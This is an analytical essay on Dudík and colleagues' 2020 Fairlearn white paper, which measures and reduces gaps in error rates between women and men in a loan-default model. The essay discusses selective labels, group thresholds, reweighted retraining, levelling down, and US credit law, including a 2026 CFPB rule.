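# Miroslav Dudík and colleagues' Fairlearn case study on unfairness in credit models

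## The white paper, the loan decision and the measures it uses

Lenders use statistical models to decide who gets a loan. A model uses an applicant's records to estimate how likely they are to stop paying, and the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk is too high. Some estimates are wrong, and the errors may affect one group of people more often than another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure such differences and look for ways to reduce them.

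In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked through one example from start to finish. They trained a model that rejects loan applications, compared its mistakes for women and men, and then altered it to bring the two groups' error rates closer together. The paper is Microsoft technical report MSR-TR-2020-34, in a version dated 22 September 2020. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Microsoft and three at EY, the accounting and consulting firm. They wrote for financial companies and hoped to show the promise of toolkits like Fairlearn for that industry. The paper is best read as a demonstration by people with a stake in the tool, who also chose the measures and the assumed costs.

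Fairlearn is an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups of people. In 2020 it consisted of a dashboard that displays a model's results by group and three algorithms for reducing the gaps. Miroslav Dudík, the white paper's first author, is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of the project. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a general introduction from May of that year, lists him as the project's technical lead. He also helped invent Fairlearn's central method, which turns a fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training runs on reweighted data. He and four co-authors presented it in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). Fairlearn began in May 2018 as the software to accompany that research. It moved from Microsoft's control to independent governance in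 2021, according to *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023).

Dudík and colleagues define unfairness by its effects on people rather than its causes, because the causes are hard to tell apart. A gap between groups may come from prejudice preserved in old data, from an assumption the developers made, or from having too few records of some group. The loan example concerns what they call an allocation harm, in which a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. (A face-recognition program that works badly on darker skin causes a quality-of-service harm.) They also hold that no single definition of fairness suits every system and that the definitions often conflict. In their view, no toolkit will "solve" fairness, though one can help within a wider system of risk management. They keep all this separate from legal discrimination, which a lender must also deal with.

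### The loan decision

Retail lenders make a large share of their decisions automatically, and one of the main inputs is a model that estimates the applicant's probability of default (PD). Default here means falling more than 90 days behind on payments during the coming year. The system automatically rejects an application if the PD is above a threshold set by the lender. If the PD is below the threshold, the system approves the application as long as it also satisfies the lender's "review rules".

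A rejected applicant has a right to an explanation, usually a list of standard reasons, called reason codes, that the software derives from the PD model. Beyond that, the applicant can only resubmit the application or hope for a manual review, which is rare, so wrong rejections tend to stand.

Dudík and colleagues simplify the second half of this procedure by assuming that everyone below the threshold satisfies the review rules and gets the loan. They can then analyze the PD model as a binary classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes. At a real lender, the review rules would presumably stop some of the risky applicants whom the case study counts as approved. The simplification also ignores uses of the PD other than approving or rejecting applicants, such as setting the interest rate, so a borrower given harsh terms would simply count as approved.

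Agarwal and colleagues built their method for binary classification. This may not be the most typical setting, since Microsoft had reported a few months earlier that practitioners relatively rarely need to fix unfairness in binary classifiers and more often need help measuring it.

### The data and the missing outcomes

Dudík and colleagues used over 300,000 loan applications from a source they do not name. Each has 121 features covering personal details, existing credit products, credit bureau information and real estate. A label records whether the applicant defaulted, and 8% did. They trained their models on 70% of the applications and used the other 30% to measure errors, with the same share of defaulters in both portions. From these round figures, the test portion has about 90,000 applications but only about 7,200 defaulters (a calculation not in the white paper), so any error rate among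 defaulters is based on far fewer people.

The features include the applicant's sex, age, postal code and marital status. Dudík and colleagues excluded sex from the model's inputs and used it only to compare the groups, but they kept features related to age and marital status. Leaving out the sensitive attribute is an old but weak safeguard. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) call it largely obsolete because a modern model can reconstruct the attribute from correlated variables.

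A bigger problem with the data is that it presumably covers only people whom a lender had already approved, since every application has a repayment outcome and nobody can default on a loan they never received. The data therefore cannot show whether the applicants that lender rejected would have repaid. A rejection in the case study means that the new model would have refused someone who in fact got a loan. Dudík and colleagues do not mention this among the limitations of their analysis.

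Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort a fairness measurement. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) studied it in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, using 7,414 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. They could not observe the missing outcomes either, so they fitted one model of which applications the bank funds and another of which funded loans default, then used both to simulate a funding decision and a repayment outcome for every applicant in the experiment. They trained scoring models, most with some correction for the missing outcomes, and compared average predicted risk for applicants from poorer regions with that for everyone else. The gap was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants across the methods they tried, including Fairlearn's,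 which had no correction for missing outcomes. The numbers don't apply to the Microsoft example, because the experiment compares regions rather than sexes and its defaults are simulated. But the result is a reason to suspect that a gap among past borrowers understates the gap among applicants.

The missing people also affect training. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a scoring model trained only on accepted applicants did worse on every measure than one trained on both accepted and rejected applicants, and a statistical correction recovered only part of the difference.

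An analyst also can't easily recover the missing outcomes from the lender's own files. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, where repayment is known only for the 4,000 that the bank accepted. One standard technique needs a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the bank's decision. None of the 13 characteristics on file met both conditions, and neither did any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club. The problem is fairly general, because lenders look for characteristics that predict repayment and base their decisions on them. Coston and colleagues instead assume that, among applicants with identical records, the ones the bank funded were no better risks than the ones it refused. That assumption fails wherever loan officers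 act on information they don't record.

### Two kinds of mistake

Dudík and colleagues compare women with men by computing a model's error rates separately for each group, a method called disaggregated evaluation. In the case study, a "positive" prediction is a prediction of default, which leads to rejection. This is the reverse of everyday usage. A false positive is therefore an applicant who is rejected but would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant who is approved but defaults.

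| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model rejects | False positive | Correct rejection |
| Model approves | Correct approval | False negative |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of applicants who repay. The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by the number who default. If 100 applicants would repay and the model rejects 30 of them, the FPR is 0.30, however many defaulters it rejects.

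Both kinds of error harm the lender and the applicant. A false positive costs the lender the profit on a good loan and denies the applicant money they would have repaid. A false negative leaves the lender with a default and the borrower with a lower credit score, a debt collector and possibly bankruptcy. This harm to the borrower matters for the choice of measure. If a loan always benefited the applicant, as college admission more or less does, one could ignore mistaken approvals when asking who suffers. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) makes this argument and concludes that comparing both error rates suits credit better than the usual alternatives.

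Three of those definitions of fairness are relevant to the example. Demographic parity requires the same rejection rate in each group, whether or not people would have repaid. True-positive-rate parity requires, in this case study, that the model reject the same share of future defaulters in each group. Equalized odds requires this and the same rejection rate in each group among people who would repay. Dudík and colleagues first introduce these names, however, with "positive" meaning that someone gets the loan, and in that sense true-positive-rate parity concerns the people who would repay.

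Chhun and colleagues use a hypothetical example to distinguish demographic parity from equalized odds. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 of 100 would. A bank that approves the 60 safest applicants in each group satisfies demographic parity, but even with perfect foresight it turns down 20 people in A who would repay and lends to 10 in B who will default. If the bank instead approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default in each group, it satisfies equalized odds. Its error rates are then the same for both groups, but it approves 74 people in A and 50 in B.

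Dudík and colleagues chose equalized odds. They measure the distance from it with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between women and men, one in FPR and the other in FNR. A value of zero means that women and men have the same FPR and the same FNR. The measure gives a percentage point of FPR the same weight as a percentage point of FNR. With 92% of applicants repaying, however, a point of FPR is about 9 people in every 1,000 applicants, while a point of FNR is fewer than one (this calculation is also not in the white paper). Dudík and colleagues concede that a more refined analysis would weight the two harms differently.

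In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor, working from representative data, will generally have unequal error rates when the groups themselves differ. Even the best model will make more mistakes on a group with many borderline applicants than on one whose members are clearly safe or clearly risky. So neither a gap in error rates nor the absence of one establishes how well a model handles each group. The gap still counts under the harm-based definition, because applicants who are wrongly rejected lose a loan whatever the explanation. The finding matters more for the remedy because, as Chhun and colleagues point out, a lender that equalizes error rates often has to deliberately raise some kind of error in one group.

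### What the mistakes cost the lender

A lender could remove every gap by rejecting everybody, so the case study also needs a measure of how well the model serves the business. The ordinary error rate would be a poor measure because, with 8% of applicants defaulting, a lender that approved everyone would be wrong only 8% of the time but would catch no defaulters.

Dudík and colleagues start from the average cost of a decision. Write FP and FN for the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and n for the number of applicants:

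cost per decision = (FP × cost of FP + FN × cost of FN) / n

FP equals the FPR times the number of applicants who repay, which is 0.92n, and FN equals the FNR times the number who default, 0.08n. Substituting gives

cost per decision = 0.92 × cost of FP × FPR + 0.08 × cost of FN × FNR

Now suppose that a false negative costs 11.5 times as much as a false positive. Since 0.08 × 11.5 = 0.92, the two rates carry equal weight. Rescaling the costs so that the weights add up to one leaves the weighted error rate:

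weighted error rate = 0.5 × FPR + 0.5 × FNR

Rejecting everyone scores 0.5 on this measure, and so does approving everyone, which makes 0.5 the mark that a useful model has to beat.

Dudík and colleagues assumed the ratio of 11.5 rather than measuring it at a lender. They say it is in line with the asymmetry they would expect and yields a simple metric. It equals the ratio of repaying to defaulting applicants in the data, 92 to 8. If 4% of the applicants had defaulted, the same simplification would have required a ratio of 24, even if the cost of a bad loan were unchanged. A lender's true ratio would depend on its interest margins and on how much it recovers after a default. It might also differ between women and men, for instance if their loans differed in size. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the same costs for both.

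## The gap between women and men, and two ways of reducing it

Dudík and colleagues trained their initial PD model with LightGBM, a library that combines many small decision trees (here 100) into one prediction. They set the rejection threshold to minimize the weighted error rate. At that threshold the model rejects about a third of applicants, and roughly five in six of those would have repaid. The five-in-six figure is calculated from the published rates and does not appear in the white paper. The model wrongly rejects creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women, and wrongly approves defaulting women more often than defaulting men.

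Dudík and colleagues then tried two remedies. One keeps the model and gives each sex its own threshold. The other, grid search, retrains the model on reweighted data.

| | Initial model | Separate thresholds | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, women | 0.27 ± 0.004 | 0.31 ± 0.004 | 0.32 ± 0.004 |
| FPR, men | 0.35 ± 0.006 | 0.31 ± 0.005 | 0.33 ± 0.005 |
| FPR, everyone | 0.30 ± 0.003 | 0.31 ± 0.003 | 0.32 ± 0.003 |
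| FNR, women | 0.37 ± 0.014 | 0.34 ± 0.014 | 0.32 ± 0.014 |
| FNR, men | 0.31 ± 0.016 | 0.35 ± 0.017 | 0.33 ± 0.016 |
| FNR, everyone | 0.34 ± 0.011 | 0.34 ± 0.011 | 0.32 ± 0.011 |
| Weighted error rate | 0.32 ± 0.006 | 0.32 ± 0.006 | 0.32 ± 0.006 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.08 ± 0.007 | 0.01 ± 0.022 | 0.01 ± 0.021 |

Both remedies nearly close the gap while barely raising the weighted error rate. A lender could also shrink the gap by moving the single threshold, but that raises the error rate much more. Reducing the equalized odds difference to 0.04 this way raises the weighted error rate to 0.40, and any single threshold with a weighted error rate below 0.34 leaves a difference of at least 0.06. Moving a single threshold shifts both groups' error rates in the same direction, so the rates are only certain to converge when the model rejects nearly everyone or nearly no one. The same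 scores can also look more or less fair depending on which threshold the lender chooses, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes this weakness of such measures in credit scoring.

### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Dudík and colleagues conclude from the initial results that women are "more likely to default when given a loan", but this doesn't follow from the FNR, which is the share of defaulters whom the model approves. The chance that an approved woman defaults also depends on what share of all women default, and the white paper doesn't report default rates by sex.

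One can estimate them from the table, however. The overall FPR is an average of the women's and men's rates, weighted by how many of the people who repay are women (w) and how many are men:

0.27w + 0.35(1 − w) = 0.30, so w = 0.625

The same sum for defaulters, with v as the women's share, gives

0.37v + 0.31(1 − v) = 0.34, so v = 0.5

Women therefore make up 62.5% of the 92% who repay and half of the 8% who default:

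women's default rate = (0.08 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.625) = 6.5%

The same calculation for men gives 10.4%. These estimates are sensitive to rounding, because the published rates have only two decimals. If the three FPRs were really 0.265, 0.345 and 0.305, w would be 0.5, and large enough rounding errors could even reverse the order of the two default rates.

The widths of the intervals allow a better estimate because they depend on the number of people in each group. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a later tutorial based on the case study, computes them as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of people. The tutorial's method also reproduces the white paper's ±0.006 for the weighted error, so Dudík and colleagues probably used it too. Solving for n across all three sets of results gives about 28,500 men who repay and 3,200 who default, a default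 rate of about 10%. The overall default rate is 8%, which puts the women's rate at about 7%.

At those rates, about 3.7% of the women whom the initial model approves would default, against 5.0% of the men, so an approved woman is probably the safer borrower. This would be the usual pattern. CGAP's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024) draws on work with over a hundred lenders in developing markets and reports that men had the better record of paying on time at very few of them.

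A difference in default rates can produce the gap by itself. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 men and 1,000 women into low-risk applicants, of whom 4% default, and high-risk applicants, of whom 16% default. These rates are exact for both sexes, and the lender rejects all high-risk applicants. Half of the men and a quarter of the women are high risk, so 10% of men and 7% of women default. The lender rejects 420 of the 900 men who would repay (47%) and 210 of the 930 women who would (23%). It approves 20 of the 100 men who default (20%) and 30 of the 70 women who do (43%). Both gaps are in the same direction as in the case study, even though the predictions are accurate and the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

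Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe a score based only on wealth, which in their example directly determines how likely people are to repay. If the groups differ in wealth, the score fails equalized odds. They then construct a second score that uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home. They show that the statistics on outcomes, scores and groups can be identical in the two cases, so no test that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. The white paper's gap is therefore a reason to examine the model's inputs.

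### A threshold for each group

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer applies the method of Hardt and colleagues to a finished model. For equalized odds, it works as follows:

1. For each sex, try every possible threshold and record the FPR and the share of defaulters caught, which is 1 − FNR. Plotted against each other, these pairs form the group's ROC curve.
2. Draw a straight line between two points on the curve wherever the line gives a better trade-off. A lender can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.
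3. Find the pairs of error rates that are achievable for both sexes. At each FPR, the group whose defaulters are harder to detect sets the limit.
4. Pick the pair with the lowest weighted error, and give each sex the threshold, or random mixture of two thresholds, that produces it.

In the case study, this makes the rule stricter for women and more lenient for men. Dudík and colleagues describe the result as a separate threshold for each group and don't mention random decisions. But Hardt and colleagues show that two fixed thresholds are enough only where the groups' curves meet. Anywhere else, some applicants get a random decision, which would be hard to explain in a reason code.

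Because of the third step, the method can do no better for any group than it does for the one it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the lender to collect better data on that group. The loss in performance was small in the case study because the model predicts about equally well for both sexes, with a weighted error of 0.32 for women and 0.33 for men (calculated from the table). *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns that ThresholdOptimizer often lowers accuracy, sometimes significantly, because it removes the whole disparity. A lender may prefer to close only part of the gap. Earlier proofs that group-specific thresholds are optimal covered only full parity, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends them to partial parity.

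ThresholdOptimizer also needs to know each applicant's sex at the moment of decision, which Dudík and colleagues describe as illegal under US credit law.

### Retraining on reweighted data

The reduction that Agarwal and colleagues developed needs the applicant's sex only during training. It starts from a constrained problem:

minimize error(h), subject to |R(a, y) − R(y)| ≤ ε for each sex a and outcome y

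Here h is the model, R(a, y) is the share of people of sex a with outcome y whom it rejects, and R(y) is the share of everyone with outcome y whom it rejects. The tolerance ε sets how much inequality to allow. The case study uses the weighted error rate for error(h).

The method attaches a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and adds the priced violations to the error. For any fixed set of prices, the best model is then the one that an ordinary training run would find if some mistakes cost more than others. With λ(a, y) as the net price for a cell, p(a, y) as that cell's share of the data and p(y) as the share of everyone with outcome y, the cost of rejecting a person changes by

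δ(a, y) = λ(a, y)/p(a, y) − [λ(women, y) + λ(men, y)]/p(y)

Among people who repay, and likewise among those who default, the method's changes to the penalties for women and men cancel out when weighted by group size. Suppose that two-thirds of the people who repay are women and that a wrongful rejection normally has a penalty of 1. If the method raises the penalty for rejecting a creditworthy man to 1.10, it lowers the penalty for rejecting a creditworthy woman to 0.95. Among defaulters, it raises the penalty for approving a woman and lowers the penalty for approving a man. The method uses these penalties as weights on the training records. If an adjustment is large enough to give the wrong decision the smaller penalty, the method also flips the record's label.

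Fairlearn has two ways of finding the right penalties for violating fairness constraints. ExponentiatedGradient first trains a model as usual, measures the gaps, raises the penalties on the constraints that the model violates and trains again. It returns a random mixture of the models it has trained, so the same application could get different answers on different days. GridSearch trains one model for each combination of penalties on a grid, and the user picks one of them. With two groups and equalized odds the grid has two dimensions, but with four groups it would need six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical. A lender that wanted to look at sex and race together would probably need ExponentiatedGradient. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends that method to decisions with more than two outcomes.

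Agarwal and colleagues prove that ExponentiatedGradient's mixture nearly satisfies the constraints and has close to the lowest error possible under them, both on the training data and on new applicants. They assume that each training run finds the best model of its type for the given weights, that this type of model is simple enough for results on the training data to carry over, and that the training data represent the people the model will score. But LightGBM builds its trees step by step and isn't guaranteed to find the best combination, and data on past borrowers don't represent all applicants. The guarantee is also weakest for the smallest cells, which here contain the defaulters.

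No such theorem covers GridSearch. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, GridSearch sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but closely matched ExponentiatedGradient on the test data. In a passage about both algorithms, Dudík and colleagues nevertheless describe the retraining as "guaranteed" to find a model that satisfies the constraints. They then report a result from GridSearch.

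### What the lender pays

Of every 10,000 applicants, 9,200 repay and 800 default. The initial model wrongly rejects 2,760 people and wrongly approves 272. The grid search model wrongly rejects 2,944 and wrongly approves 256. It therefore turns away 184 more people who would have repaid and stops 16 more defaulters. Since 16 × 11.5 = 184, the two changes cancel exactly at the assumed cost ratio. (These sums and the ones below are not in the white paper.)

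At other ratios they don't cancel. If a default costs the lender 5 times as much as a lost good loan, the switch to grid search costs as much as losing 104 good loans, which adds 2.5% to the total cost of errors. If a default costs 20 times as much, the switch saves the equivalent of 136 good loans, which cuts the total by 1.7%. A lender with a different ratio would have chosen a different threshold and trained for different costs, so these figures compare the two published models, not the best such a lender could do.

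The exact cancellation is partly due to rounding, since the 184 could be anything from about 90 to 280. The weighted error shows no statistically significant increase, but an interval of ±0.006 corresponds to about 110 good loans per 10,000 applicants, so a real increase of that size could go undetected. All these calculations also assume equal costs for women and men, a simplification that the white paper acknowledges and Fairlearn repeats in its tutorial.

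### Levelling down

Grid search equalizes wrongful rejections mostly by rejecting more creditworthy women. Their FPR rises from 0.27 to 0.32, while the men's falls only from 0.35 to 0.33. With the default rates estimated above, this means about 310 more creditworthy women rejected per 10,000 applicants and about 60 fewer creditworthy men. (The net figure differs from 184 because of rounding.)

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Using deeper decision trees and three different fairness constraints, they ran the example from Fairlearn's quick-start guide, which applies ExponentiatedGradient to census data. Each time, the method reached parity by improving the rate for one sex and worsening it for the other. They explain that changing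 borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and that both groups have some. A method that seeks equality with the smallest loss of accuracy will therefore change decisions in both.

The criticism fits the case study well because the white paper sets no limit on the number of loans, so rejecting a woman does not free up a loan for a man. The problem also occurs outside simulations. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain advertisements. The system reduced the measured disparities but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

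The best reply is that wrongful approvals hurt borrowers too. Women's FNR falls from 0.37 to 0.32, so about 23 fewer women per 10,000 applicants default. But 310 other women lose a loan they would have repaid, so women benefit overall only if a default is more than about 13 times as harmful to the borrower as a wrongful rejection. That is possible, given what bankruptcy can do to someone, but the white paper has no evidence on it, and the 11.5 is an assumption about the lender's costs.

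*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a requirement that no group's risk rise above its level before the intervention. The grid search model meets this requirement if risk means the weighted error, which stays at about 0.32 for women and 0.33 for men, but not if risk means wrongful rejection. Anyone applying the requirement would therefore still have to decide which harm matters more.

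Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which replaces equality with a minimum standard for every group. For the case study, this could mean leaving the women's threshold alone and relaxing only the men's. In the published results, separate thresholds lowered men's FPR by 0.04 and raised their FNR by 0.04. If the two rates kept changing in that proportion, bringing men's FPR down to the women's 0.27 would raise their FNR to about 0.39, close to the women's 0.37, and the lender's cost of errors would rise by only about 1%. This is a rough extrapolation, and the true cost would probably be somewhat higher because each further reduction in FPR tends to let through more defaulters. More men would also end up in default. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that levelling up is a family of criteria, since someone must still choose what to guarantee.

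### How firm the figures are

The final gap of 0.01 has an interval of about ±0.02, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03. Even if women and men had identical FNRs, samples of this size would typically show a difference of nearly 0.01. The fall from 0.08 to 0.01 is much too large to be sampling noise.

The way Dudík and colleagues chose the model may also make the result look better than it is. They reported the grid search model with the lowest equalized odds difference, number 7 in a series that runs to at least 32. They describe training and test data but no separate validation set for making this choice. If they compared the candidates on the test data, the chosen model's low score is probably partly due to luck, which the published interval doesn't account for. The usual precaution is to choose the model on one set of data and measure it on another.

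The initial gap may also depend on the model's settings. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested a range of scoring models on a database of retail borrowers. Most of the models that did not use gender passed the statistical tests of fairness, but some highly non-linear ones failed, and training settings made a large difference to the results. Dudík and colleagues report the initial gap for one LightGBM model with default settings.

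The grid search model did not have sex among its inputs, so it could treat women and men differently only through correlated features, which Hurlin and colleagues note can reveal group membership in combination. It presumably did so in the case study, since women's FPR rose while men's fell. Because the adjustment follows these features and not the person's sex, a woman whose records resemble those of a typical male applicant would get the more lenient treatment meant for men, and a man whose records are more typical of women would be treated more strictly. There can be many such cases even when the averages for the two sexes are equal.

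They can also hide new gaps between other groups. In *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient reduced failed fairness checks from five to four in one example but introduced a new failure for an age group. Dudík and colleagues had data on their applicants' ages and marital status but reported error rates only by sex.

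## What credit law allows a lender to do with these methods

Separate thresholds and retraining both brought women's and men's error rates together, but a US lender may not be free to use either. Dudík and colleagues call separate thresholds illegal. They acknowledge that retraining "might be legally problematic" because it uses applicants' sex, even though the finished model does not. They also say that a lender would have to review inputs related to age and marital status, and they note that none of this is legal advice.

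The main statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex, marital status, race, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender treats an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

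The initial PD model doesn't use sex, so its higher rejection rate for creditworthy men raises at most a question of disparate impact. The remedies do use sex, which raises a question of disparate treatment. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Lenders therefore have much less federal legal reason to use the remedies, which could still be challenged as disparate treatment.

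### Using sex at the moment of decision

Dudík and colleagues appear to be right about separate thresholds. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a variable, but no other protected characteristic. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact, keeps that sentence. A threshold that depends on the applicant's sex makes sex a variable in the decision. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, also expect little uptake in credit for methods that need a protected characteristic at decision time.

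Regulation B treats age differently by allowing scoring systems to favour elderly applicants. Dudík and colleagues describe a narrow exception that lets lenders set different thresholds by age.

Many lenders wouldn't have data on applicants' sex anyway. Federal law requires certain mortgage lenders to record it, but for other loans Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, as long as answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that lenders very rarely do this, possibly because they fear that the data would support claims of bias. An ordinary US lender would therefore struggle with even the first step of the case study, comparing error rates by sex.

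### Age and marital status as inputs

The white paper is less strict about marital status than the regulation. The commentary prohibits using marital status as a variable in a scoring system because it is a protected characteristic. If the PD model used it directly, a US lender would have to remove it.

A lender may use age if its scoring system is empirically derived and statistically sound, and if the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The lender must also keep revalidating the system on its own data. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each characteristic, so anyone can see how age counts. The effect of age in a model made of 100 decision trees can depend on the other inputs, so the lender would have to test how the model treats age, and test again after each retraining.

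### Using sex in training

It is less clear whether a lender may use sex to train a model that doesn't take it as an input. The commentary's ban on protected characteristics as variables doesn't settle this, since sex is not a variable in the finished model. Dudík and colleagues say the question is under debate and cite work by Bent, by Harned and Wallach, by Hellman and by Nachbar.

In Kumar and colleagues' summary, some scholars, including Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, one of the white paper's authors, worry that adjusting a model in advance to make it fairer could itself be disparate treatment. Another scholar has compared such adjustments to racial quotas. But Pauline Kim describes many situations in which race-conscious decisions do not count as disparate treatment. She considers it lawful to remove bias from a process, such as by correcting biased data, but expects close legal scrutiny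 of methods that resemble a quota. Kumar and colleagues conclude that regulators could lawfully encourage some of these methods, and they criticize the lack of guidance.

Grid search is hard to place on either side of Kim's distinction. Like a quota, it has a numerical target for each sex, but the target is for error rates, not the number of loans, and two applicants with identical records get the same decision. However, it is designed to penalize mistakes about women and men differently. A lender also couldn't easily defend it as a correction of biased data, because nobody has shown that these data are biased. The default rates estimated earlier suggest that the gap may come from a real difference in risk.

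Regulation B also prohibits a lender from considering information collected only for a self-test when it evaluates creditworthiness. Training a PD model on such information might break that rule.

Microsoft and EY took a stricter view in a follow-up paper that shares two authors with the white paper. In *Identifying, measuring, and mitigating individual unfairness for supervised learning models*, Shahsavarifar, Chandran and colleagues (2023) write that ECOA and similar rules prohibit using sensitive information in model training, but then narrow this to training that uses the information to make predictions more accurate.

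To stay within credit law, Dudík and colleagues split training into two steps. They first use a small part of the data, including gender, to learn a measure of how similar two applicants are. They then train the credit model on the rest of the data, without gender, using the measure to check that similar applicants get similar treatment. They think this is more likely to comply than the other methods they considered.

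Grid search would probably fail their test, because it uses sex throughout the main training. It might pass the narrower version, since its purpose is to equalize error rates, not to improve accuracy. The first step is also not fully separate from the final model, because the similarity measure that shapes the final model depends on what the first step learned from gender. A court might not see much difference between that and using gender directly.

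### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the older understanding of ECOA, disparate-impact law gave lenders a reason to look for models like the ones in the case study. Kumar and colleagues describe how such a case proceeds:

1. The claimant identifies a specific policy that disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender responds that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
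3. The claimant can answer that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or policy that would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity.

Courts generally expect claimants to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, so the FPR matters more than the overall rejection rate. The initial model approves 73% of creditworthy women and 65% of creditworthy men, a ratio of 0.89. This calculation is not in the white paper. In employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common rule of thumb for a warning sign, so by that standard the men in the case study would not have an obvious claim. As of 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to credit scores, and part of the reason for lenders' success was that regulators interpreted business need generously.

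The white paper includes a chart that a lender could use to search for an alternative. It plots each model's weighted error rate on the horizontal axis and its equalized odds difference on the vertical axis. A lender could decide how much extra error to accept, rule out every model above that limit, and look for the remaining model with the smallest equalized odds difference. Several grid search models have a much smaller difference than the initial model at almost the same error. Dudík and colleagues report results for model 7 and name models 27 and 32 as other candidates. A lender that had seen this chart and kept the initial model would have had trouble arguing that no alternative existed.

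The claimant would still have to defend the measures on both axes. The weighted error rate depends on an assumed cost ratio, and the equalized odds difference can shrink without much benefit to the group that complained. Under Regulation B, it used to matter whether the lender could meet its need by means "less disparate in their impact". Model 7 would meet that standard, even though it narrows the gap mostly by rejecting more women who are creditworthy.

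A lender might also find an alternative without using sex in training. Kumar and colleagues suggest that one team could measure a model's disparities and another could adjust the model without direct access to the protected data. They think such indirect methods may be easier to defend. Their example is changing the overall approval threshold, but this sharply raises the error rate in the case study. Trying different training settings seems more promising, because Hurlin and colleagues found that these settings greatly affected the fairness of credit models.

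### The 2026 rule

The CFPB's rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. It deletes the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact, and adds that ECOA does not provide for it. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The regulation therefore allows a model that reconstructs sex from other inputs if no one intended it to.

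The CFPB bases its argument mainly on the statute's text. The Supreme Court has relied on phrases about an action's effects when finding disparate-impact liability in other discrimination laws. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. ECOA, by contrast, only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" a characteristic. The CFPB argues that the Federal Reserve, which first wrote the effects test into the regulation, relied entirely on congressional reports and never examined the statute's wording.

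The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race or sex, which can lead them to treat similar applicants differently. It considers such treatment unconstitutional.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Opponents pointed out that under ECOA the size of punitive damages depends partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that this wording could refer to degrees of intent. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They noted, too, that in 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination.

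Their best argument is probably that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no language about effects. The CFPB answers that other parts of the Act supported the Court's reading, including an exemption for property appraisers, and that ECOA has nothing similar. But it acknowledges that Congress added the exemption well after the original section.

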